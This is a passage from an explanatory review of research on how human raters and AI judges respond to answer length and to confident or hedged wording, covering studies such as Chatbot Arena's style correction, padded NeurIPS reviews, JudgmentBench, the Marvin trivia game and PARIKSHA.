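Five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a small change in strength could move a model many places. Length had by far the largest weight, but it doesn't explain every move. Correcting for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and correcting for formatting moved it up eight.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A model that reasons step by step writes a longer answer and may also reach a better one, and the regression attributes that improvement to length. If longer answers tend to be better, the length coefficient of 0.249 overstates the voters' verbosity bias, and the corrected ranking underrates models whose extra length improved their answers.

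The site is now called Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the current account of the method, lists the same four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method by adding the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive sentiment. The extended method is still observational, as Arena acknowledges. The ranking code is now public, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* links to a log of every change to the method since July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

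### Experiments that change the length

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect because the researcher decides which answers are long. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make people trust an answer more. Participants read a multiple-choice exam question or a trivia question, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

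In the main experiment, 179 people judged 40 questions each, with explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

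Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The evidence for the first difference was strong, with the data 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it didn't. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. The data were about four times more likely if there was no difference between the two than if there was one.

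The longer explanations gave reasons for the answer rather than padding, so a reader might sensibly trust the answer more. But the models also gave reasons for wrong answers, and most participants knew too little to find the flaws. On the multiple-choice questions, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. The experiment measured trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two.

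Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023) ran a cleaner test of verbosity bias, although on texts written by people. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, and padded them by hand from an average of 268 words to 755. To do this, they repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in full. The 458 evaluators were reviewers and senior reviewers at the conference who had not seen the original reviews. Each received one review at random, either original or padded, along with the paper.

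The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. If one evaluation of each version were picked at random, the padded version would have a 64% chance of scoring higher, with ties split evenly (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). Because the padding contained nothing useful, this is direct evidence of verbosity bias among people who review papers themselves. But the padding nearly tripled the length, so the result may not apply to an answer with just one unnecessary sentence.

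In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to 30 legal tasks, and practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs. The lawyers picked the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so they might simply have been picking the longer text.

Twelve of the lawyers later returned for 300 more comparisons. Yang and colleagues kept each excellent version and had the model rewrite the weaker one to a new length. If the weaker version had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one, the target was now 400 words longer. The lawyers had picked the excellent version in 70.3% of the original comparisons, and picked it in 43.7% of the new ones.

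To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

share before = 50% + Q + L
share after = 50% + Q − L

L is the contribution of length, and Q is the contribution of all other differences. L is half the drop, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excellent version's original 20.3-point advantage. This estimate is imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points. The rewritten rivals may also have contained more useful analysis. If so, the lawyers had a good reason to change their minds, and L is not all bias.

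In the original comparisons, the size of the difference in length had little effect on the lawyers' choices. They picked the better version 64.0% of the time when the lengths differed by fewer than about 340 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than about 960. The lawyers may have noticed which text was longer without considering how much longer it was.

### Why readers treat length as a sign of strength

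Psychologists studied this shortcut long before chatbots existed. In a 1984 experiment that Steyvers and colleagues cite, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a new exam. Students whom the exam would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam paid more attention to quality, and extra weak arguments did not persuade them. People with little at stake seem to judge a case by the number of arguments rather than their quality.

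Steyvers and colleagues also cite a 2006 paper by Daniel Oppenheimer, but it fits their point less well. The paper is about difficult vocabulary rather than text length, and it found that needlessly long words make a writer seem less intelligent. Padding that makes an answer harder to read might therefore count against the answer.

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, which psychologists call the lens model. Readers can't directly observe whether an answer is informative, so they infer it from visible cues. In PRISM, length was the feature most closely linked to how factual and informative people thought an answer was. The reasons people gave for their choices were closely related to their impressions of the answer, but hardly related to its length. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be sincere and still have relied on length, so asking raters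 for their reasons is a poor way to detect the bias.

### When the preference weakens or reverses

The preference for longer answers depends on the request. In PRISM, the reward for length was larger for controversial topics and long prompts. It was 5.56 points at the average prompt length and fell by 1.38 points for each standard deviation by which the prompt was shorter. A prompt would have to be about four standard deviations shorter than average for the reward to disappear, so short prompts weakened the preference without reversing it. A reversal is more likely when the request calls for brevity, as a request for a summary does. It can also happen with longer answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) records 248 cases in which people chose the concise answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one.

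People also differ in how much they favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimate an average weight for length of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17, both on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people have a negative weight, meaning they tend to prefer shorter answers. Participants whose written feedback in other conversations asked for shorter answers rewarded length less than those whose feedback asked for longer ones.

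Expertise did not reverse the preference in either experiment with professionals. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, padding raised the scores given by senior reviewers by 0.39 points and those given by ordinary reviewers by 0.58, but the difference may be due to chance because there were only 124 senior reviewers. The lawyers in the other experiment had a median of ten years in practice.

Petty and Cacioppo's result suggests that raters would rely less on length if they had more at stake or more time. Public voters have little at stake and little time. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a chatbot arena run by the French government, notes that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. Paying workers a fixed amount per label could also encourage careless reading, because it rewards speed, while a bonus for catching errors would reward careful reading. None of these experiments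 varied pay or time limits, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Pay and generous time limits are not enough by themselves. Many of the lawyers were paid, and they could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison, but their median time was under two minutes. Yang and colleagues suggest that they may have saved time by favouring the longer text. Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators, by contrast, were unpaid volunteers, according to the published version of the study (2025).

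Detailed instructions may not be enough to remove the effect of length either. Those evaluators also scored each review on four criteria, and padding raised all four scores. The lawyers scored some documents against a detailed checklist instead of comparing them, which took a median of 4.7 minutes per document. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the length reversal with the checklist, so it is unclear whether this slower method would have reduced the effect.

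### Whether people are right to want more detail

One objection is that longer answers usually contain more information, so people who prefer them are judging well. Some evidence supports this. PRISM's designers capped the length of answers, and the median answer was only 57 words long. Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback for explicit requests and found that 24% of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. The search missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Yang and colleagues point out that good answers in legal work often cover exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes space.

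The objection doesn't explain the results for the padded peer reviews, which contained no extra detail. Padding had its largest effect on the coverage score, which rose by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale because the evaluators mistook extra words for extra content.

Relying on length led these evaluators to the wrong score, even though they had the review and the paper in front of them. Length may still be a reasonable shortcut for a reader who can't check the content. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations, so length may often be a fair sign of a careful review.

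The padded reviews show that people have a verbosity bias, but not how much of their ordinary preference for longer AI answers it explains. The effect of length on the lawyers' judgements could be entirely bias, or much of it could be a fair reward for added analysis. To find out, researchers could give raters three versions of the same AI answer: the original, a padded copy and an equally long copy with useful detail. The preference for the padded copy over the original would measure the bias, and any further preference for the detailed copy would measure how much people value the detail.

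## Measuring how human raters respond to confident and hedged wording

It is harder to make an answer sound more confident without changing what it claims than to pad it without adding anything useful. Two studies took different approaches, and their results seem to conflict. Hosking and colleagues had models write whole answers in a confident or a cautious manner, and crowdworkers rated the assertive ones higher. Zhou and colleagues studied single phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure", and found no preference for phrases of certainty in the preference labels they analysed.

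### Answers written to sound sure or unsure

Hosking and colleagues followed their study of quality ratings and errors with an experiment on tone. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do everyday tasks, either with no instruction about tone or with one of four. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very familiar with the topic. Another was to respond cautiously, defensively and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with it. The other two were to use technical language and to use words suited to a child. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions.

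Three groups judged the 1,500 answers. One rated overall quality from 1 to 5, one marked which of seven errors each answer contained, and one rated how assertive and how complex the language was. Nobody could work in more than one group, so rating an answer's tone could not influence a person's judgment of its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

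The table gives the share of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in the cautious answers, about a fifth in the ordinary ones and fewer than a tenth in the assertive ones. They marked inconsistencies, meaning places where an answer misrepresents the material in the request, at a rate of 8.5% in cautious answers and 5.0% in ordinary ones, although the researchers found almost the same rate in both (14.6% and 15.2%).

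Repetition is easier to spot than factual errors because readers don't have to look anything up. Even so, crowdworkers marked repetition in only 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. A confident tone may therefore make people read less critically, as well as making them more likely to believe claims they can't check. Technical language had a similar effect on how often crowdworkers marked repetition, but it barely changed how many factual errors they marked.

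The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements. A confident tone could create a good first impression and so lead people to find fewer errors.

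### What changed along with the tone

Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 between quality and complexity. Cautious answers received the lowest ratings, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than ordinary ones.

Hosking and colleagues point out that people may judge an answer to be assertive because it is good, so these figures don't show that people reward an assertive manner for its own sake. Crowdworkers rated assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness", which asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. Good answers tend to be persuasive, so this wording may have produced part of the correlation.

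The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, a model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A reader could mark that answer down without any bias against caution. Refusals made up 3.5% of ordinary answers and 24% of cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues removed refusals from the comparison of error rates, but a reply about the wrong drink isn't a refusal, so it could remain.

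Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues report that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Raters may therefore have seemed to dislike caution partly because they disliked short answers.

The error rates come from experts who had designed the study and knew its hypothesis, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are not strictly unbiased. The samples were also small. If the 300 examples were split evenly, each version had about 60, and the reported rates are consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57 for the assertive version and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so it is uncertain whether assertive answers contained more errors. The evidence of bias doesn't depend on this difference, because crowdworkers marked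 fewer errors in assertive answers and there was no sign that those answers contained fewer. But the errors in assertive answers may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

Hosking and colleagues also asked whether RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raised assertiveness more than it raised quality. But the two models differ in size, maker and training data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. A controlled test would compare two copies of one model, only one of them trained with RLHF.

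### Relying on an AI called Marvin

Zhou and colleagues kept differences in content from affecting their results by showing people only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's", without the answer. In their trivia game, 25 people in the United States saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with one of these openings, and chose between relying on the agent's answer and looking it up later. They relied on the agent 86% of the time when the opening was plain, 89% when it contained a strengthener (wording that expresses confidence) and 10% when it contained a weakener (wording that expresses doubt).

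Those averages hide a finely graded response to individual phrases:

| Opening | Share of players who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly certain it's | 64% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |

Most of the weakeners in the game contained two hedges, such as "I'm not sure" followed by "maybe", so the 10% average overstates how strongly people react to a single mild hedge like "I think". Plain openings did almost as well as strengtheners, which Zhou and colleagues take to mean that people hear unmarked statements as confident.

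In three further versions of the game, new groups of 25 saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether Marvin had been right. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, players made the better choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Players made the better choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, although Marvin made no more such mistakes. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five right answers, and players made the better choice 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

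Early in the overconfident version, players relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners, and only 66% of those answers were right. Zhou and colleagues describe these players as relying too much on Marvin, but under the scoring rules, relying on an answer that is right 66% of the time gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average. Players who couldn't tell which answers were wrong would have done best by relying on all of them. Their losses came from Marvin's misleading wording and don't show that they gave that wording too much weight.

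*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same heavy reliance on strengtheners in every language tested, so the result isn't limited to English speakers in the United States.

### Markers in preference labels

Zhou and colleagues also searched four preference datasets for epistemic markers. Three were HH-RLHF and two OpenAI datasets, one of summaries and one of answers that cite web pages. The fourth has "synthetic" in its name, so its labels may not reflect human choices.

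| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Containing a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Containing a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Strengtheners and weakeners were both more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

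That conclusion fits the figures, but they also show an equally large preference for plain texts over texts with strengtheners. The effects are small, and the counts don't control for anything else in the texts. A text that says "I'm not sure" may also give a vague answer or none at all, and a rater could reject it for that reason.

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was trained on these datasets. Its average scores for bare openings such as "I think it's" were 4.03 for plain ones, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. The labels would suggest the same order but much smaller gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of about 2.7 between strengtheners and weakeners means that 94 raters in 100 would choose the strengthener, whereas the difference in the labels is only 8%.

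The reward model's scores for replies that break off before the answer may be a poor guide to how it scores real answers, because such fragments are unlike the texts it was trained on. The people in the trivia game saw the same kind of fragment but knew that an answer would follow. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the reward model amplified the human preference.

Models also change their use of markers after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one fine-tuned on human-written examples and one trained with RLHF. Only the RLHF version produced more strengtheners than weakeners. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed in the same way, but the chat version had gone through both kinds of training, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

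This result seems surprising because the labels didn't favour strengtheners, but the prompts may explain it. Of the study's 49 prompts, 40 told the model to express how certain it was, and a model that has learned to avoid weakeners can do so only with a strengthener. When not asked for a marker, the models studied nearly always gave plain answers.

### Caveats and non-answers

Searching for set phrases misses most of the ways an answer can be cautious. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the recurring differences between answers instead of choosing them in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then broke each difference down into a few features, and a language model described each feature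 in words. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. The estimates are therefore less open to the objection that cautious answers lose because they are short.

The table lists the features most closely related to confidence. The effects are changes in the predicted win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect |
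|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying uncertain or neutral | −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing such as disclaimers | −21 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 |

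People did not reward certainty in every dataset. The PRISM raters, who often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, marked down both definitive opinions and failures to answer. In Community Alignment, where people chose among answers written to reflect different values, tailoring the advice to the user's circumstances made almost no difference to their choices. The Reddit data cover comments written by people, who may be upvoted for being definitive when a chatbot would not be.

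Most of the features that lost badly combine doubt with a failure to answer. But in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, one feature's description includes tentative wording and doesn't mention refusal. Answers with that feature won 3 points more often, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance. So the large penalties may be mainly for failing to answer.

Movva and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Community Alignment, where answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. This is probably because users had asked about things like formal clothes or building a website, where sustainability was irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in general. Movva and colleagues warn of the same danger in HH-RLHF, where raters may have wanted a direct answer but a model could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

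These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the features caused the choices. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results are more about advice and opinion than facts. Because Zhou and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, the agreement between the two papers on that dataset isn't independent confirmation.

### Three different responses to confidence

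The two main studies appear to conflict largely because they define confident wording differently. In the sloe gin example, the assertive answer begins "Sure!" and goes straight to the recipe. Zhou and colleagues would probably count it as a plain statement because it has no strengthener such as "I'm certain". "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" also sounds assertive without a strengthener. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of assertive and cautious answers is mostly between plain statements and hedged ones, and both studies find that hedged answers do worse than plain statements.

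Both studies also conflate several rater responses that can occur separately. For example, a rater might dislike hedges but still catch every error, or might rate the confident and hedged versions equally but miss more errors in the confident one.

| Response | What would demonstrate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Liking an assertive manner | Higher ratings for the assertive version when content and length stay the same | A correlation of 0.68, but content and length changed too |
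| Disliking hedges | A hedged answer loses to a plain one that makes the same claim | Small differences in preference labels, where some hedged texts may not have answered the question |
| Overlooking errors | Raters miss more of the same known errors in the confident version | Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, but the errors were not the same ones |

The evidence that raters overlook errors is the strongest of these, because the study compared human judgements with a separate check of the answers. None of the evidence comes from showing people a large set of paired, complete answers that differ only in a marker of confidence or doubt, though the EMBER benchmark for AI judges includes a small human test. In a larger test, raters would have to mark errors as well as choose between versions.

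### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists call the tendency to trust confident speakers the confidence heuristic. J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen proposed it in 1995 as a model of how two people with the same goal share what they know. It assumes that speakers sound more confident when they know more, and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. If both assumptions hold, a listener who follows the more confident person usually follows the better-informed one. The model doesn't apply when interests diverge, as they do between a used-car dealer and a customer.

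In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether better-informed people are more confident and whether their confidence persuades others. Pairs of people judged the sizes of shapes and earned money for good joint decisions, but only one partner on each trial had strong evidence. That partner was usually more confident, and the pair chose the better-supported answer about 85% of the time. Pairs did about as well by instant message as face to face, so people don't need to hear a voice to pick up on confidence.

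Many of these conversations contained no explicit statement of confidence. The partner with strong evidence proposed an answer first on 73% of trials, and partners who proposed first tended to be more persuasive whether or not their evidence was strong. Players' trust in Marvin's plain openings fits this pattern, since giving an answer without comment is already a sign of confidence.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge fails when the two don't match. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers, one whose stated probabilities were reasonably accurate and one who was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable. Language models can also sound confident when they are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues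 gave nine models multiple-choice questions, only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right.

Pulford and colleagues cite research in which listeners assumed at first that confidence reflected accuracy, then lost trust in speakers who turned out to be wrong. Raters who label answers from unnamed models can seldom learn this way, because the next answer may come from a different model and nobody tells them whether the last one was right.

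Research on advice also suggests that people dislike some expressions of uncertainty but not others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the exception was a confident adviser who added "probably". In later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), adding a range to a forecast generally made people more inclined to follow it.

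An adviser who seems unsure of the subject is different from one who knows it well enough to say how uncertain the outcome is. Most of the weakeners that Zhou and colleagues tested in their game make the speaker seem unsure of the subject. The studies behind this distinction concerned forecasts of uncertain events, however, and a range makes less sense as an answer to a question about a capital city.

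Strengtheners may also be less convincing when they refer to the speaker, as the title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) states. This could help explain why strengtheners didn't beat plain statements in the labels, since the ones models used most were "I am confident" and "I am certain". But there was no sign of the effect in the trivia game, where players relied on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time and "It is certain it's" 92% of the time, a difference of one player out of 25.

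### When it is reasonable to mark down a hedge

A hedge deserves a low mark when it replaces an answer, as in the reply about ordinary gin, or when the writer had no reason for doubt. Players lost points when Marvin hedged on right answers, because the hedges led them to look up answers they could have used.

Treating a hedge as a sign of error can also be reasonable. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice test, 32% of the answers with weakeners were right, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners, so a rater who couldn't check the answers would have been sensible to choose the more confident one. This works only if a model's confidence varies with its accuracy, because a model that always sounds sure gives the reader no reason to trust it more. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a rational person whose adviser is about as accurate as they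 are would not be influenced by the adviser's average level of confidence.

Whether a hedge is useful also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains 1 point, relying on a wrong one loses *c* points, and checking gains nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it pays off on average when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

In the trivia game *c* was 1, so any answer more likely to be right than wrong was worth relying on. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a hedge that makes the reader stop to check does more harm than good. For a question about the dose of a drug, *c* might be 9. An answer is then worth relying on only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right, and relying on the 70% answer loses 2 points on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2). Here the hedge protects the reader, so a rater who marks it down is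 making a mistake.

Raters usually compare answers to one question at a time, so they don't see how often a model is wrong overall, which makes it hard for them to reward a useful hedge. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, and a rater compares a confident and a hedged version of each. Even a rater who always knows the truth would favour confidence overall, preferring the confident version of the about 70 right answers and the hedged version of the rest.

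Suppose instead that the rater notices only a fifth of the errors, roughly the share that crowdworkers caught in ordinary answers in the experiment on tone. The rater then picks the hedged version 6 times and the confident version 94 times. Each choice is reasonable given what the rater noticed, but the labels make hedging look almost useless even though the model is wrong 30% of the time.

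## Comparing AI judges with human raters on length

People reward extra length even when it is only padding, as the evaluators of the padded peer reviews did. An AI judge that favours longer answers may therefore be no more biased than the people it replaces. In most comparisons where both rate the same answers, AI judges favour length more than people do, but the difference is often small, and one large comparison found the opposite.

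### When people chose the shorter answer

Saito and colleagues first tested GPT-4 without a human comparison. Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including one for a travel post about Hawaii. GPT-4 judged pairs of these answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw unless the two verdicts matched. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the lengths were far apart. But the longer answers may also have been better.

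Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people, using the human labels in HH-RLHF. Each model read both versions of a conversation and decided which assistant was more helpful. The models usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer version, but often picked the longer version when people had chosen the shorter. GPT-4 went against the human choice 32.8 percentage points more often when that choice was the shorter version, and GPT-3.5 did so 42.8 points more often. People in this dataset also tended to favour longer texts, so the models seem to have shared a human preference but held it more strongly.

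Noisy human labels can inflate this kind of gap. If the HH-RLHF raters were as reliable as the InstructGPT contractors, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, each rater would err in about 16% of pairs, assuming independent errors. A judge that was always right would then show GPT-4's gap only if the longer text were better in about 77% of pairs, and people would choose the longer text in about 68%. But the chosen texts in HH-RLHF are only 16 characters longer on average, so the two texts in a pair would typically have to differ by only 44 characters. Noise therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

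The question the judges were asked may explain another part of the gap. HH-RLHF also contains conversations that people labelled for harmlessness, where a short refusal can be the right choice. If the sample included these, asking GPT-4 only about helpfulness would have widened the gap.

To compare the influence of length and correctness, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judge 12 kinds of answer, including "Correct + Short" and "Several Minor Factual Errors". They gave each kind an Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, as in chess. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers with several minor errors scored 1206 and short correct answers scored 1096. Under the usual Elo formula, a 110-point lead means that the flawed answer would win about 65% of direct comparisons. GPT-4 sometimes preferred even answers with major errors to short correct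 ones, although it had detected the errors.

Wu and Aji found the strongest bias towards long answers in GPT-4 and the weakest in the experts. Part of this difference may come from how often each rater picked a winner. The crowdworkers and experts were often undecided, which kept the answers' ratings near the starting value of 1000. A rater who favours long answers but often can't decide will produce a smaller rating gap than a decisive rater with the same preference. The short answers may also have left out something useful, so GPT-4's preference against them may not be purely verbosity bias, but its preference for answers with known errors is harder to defend.

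### Questions in ten Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA*, a much larger comparison by Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The researchers collected answers from 30 models to 20 questions about health, money and local culture in each of ten Indian languages. Native speakers compared the answers on their phones and explained each choice aloud. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs, and the majority decided the result. GPT-4 judged the same pairs under similar instructions.

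GPT-4 and human raters both favoured the longer answer. The preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and people did so slightly more often. Watts and colleagues suggest that very long answers may have contained gibberish, because many models write poorly in the languages tested.

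The human lead is small enough that majority voting could explain it. If each rater had an independent 57% chance of choosing the longer answer, a majority of three raters would choose it about 60% of the time.

Ties also complicate the comparison, because people declared more of them than GPT-4, which tended to pick a winner even when both answers were bad. If the reported rates leave ties out, they cover different sets of pairs for people and for GPT-4. People may have declared ties on exactly the pairs where the answers differed in little but length.

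In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people and GPT-4 also showed similar preferences. GPT-4 chose both the detailed and the concise answers over the standard references slightly more often than people did, so neither showed a consistently stronger preference for length.

### Differences between judges

These early comparisons mostly used GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about other judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark published in November, measures the length bias of several judges relative to human annotators. A positive score means the judge favours longer answers more than the annotators do. GPT-4o-mini scored +11.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B +9.9, while Qwen2.5-7B scored −1.9 and Phi-4-mini −2.0. The average was +4.7, or +6.5 excluding three judges that the paper classes as having low validity.

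Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini are small models, so their slightly negative scores could come from random errors in their verdicts rather than a preference for brevity.

The human baseline also varies with the language and the question. Annotators favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. A judge could pick long answers very often in Hindi and still be less biased than people, so its raw preference rate in one language is a poor guide to how it compares with people in another.

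### Pairs that people called a tie

Another way to compare AI judges with people is to look at pairs in which people saw no difference in quality. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, did this with spoken answers. They converted conversations from Chatbot Arena into synthetic speech and played the answers to models that process audio, including GPT-4o-Audio and several versions of Gemini. To test the effect of length, they kept pairs that the original voters had called a tie and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens.

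Every model preferred the longer speech more often than the shorter one (p < 0.01 for each). However, the human ties came from people who had read the answers, and no human raters compared the recordings. A listener can't skim, so people might judge a long spoken answer more harshly than the same answer on a screen.

*PRIMEAPE* reports a similar result for text. When annotators called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

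A judge that prefers the longer answer in pairs people rated as ties may be no more biased than people are. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of all other pairs, and some voters click "tie" at random because they don't want to read both answers. A judge with the same taste as people would pick the longer answer in 60% of these careless ties too. But if voters had read every tied pair carefully and found the answers equally good, the same 60% would be a bias that people did not show on those pairs. Having several more people rate each tied pair would help distinguish the two cases.

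A bias on close pairs may also have little effect on a ranking of models. GPT-4o-Audio ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 before any adjustments. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to ties making up only about a fifth of the data and to the bias not favouring particular models. The same bias would matter more in training, where each verdict can become a preference label.

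### Academic advice on Reddit

Only one comparison suggests that people and an AI judge have opposite preferences on length. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared Reddit users' votes with GPT-5.1's choices on pairs of comments from two forums, one on academic life and one on legal problems. They used much the same method as Movva and colleagues.

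On the academic forum, many of the features this method found measured how wordy and formal a comment was. Reddit users generally preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. The method holds the difference in word count constant, so its estimates describe a wordy, formal manner rather than length alone. They can't be used to calculate how often GPT-5.1 picked the longer comment in a pair.

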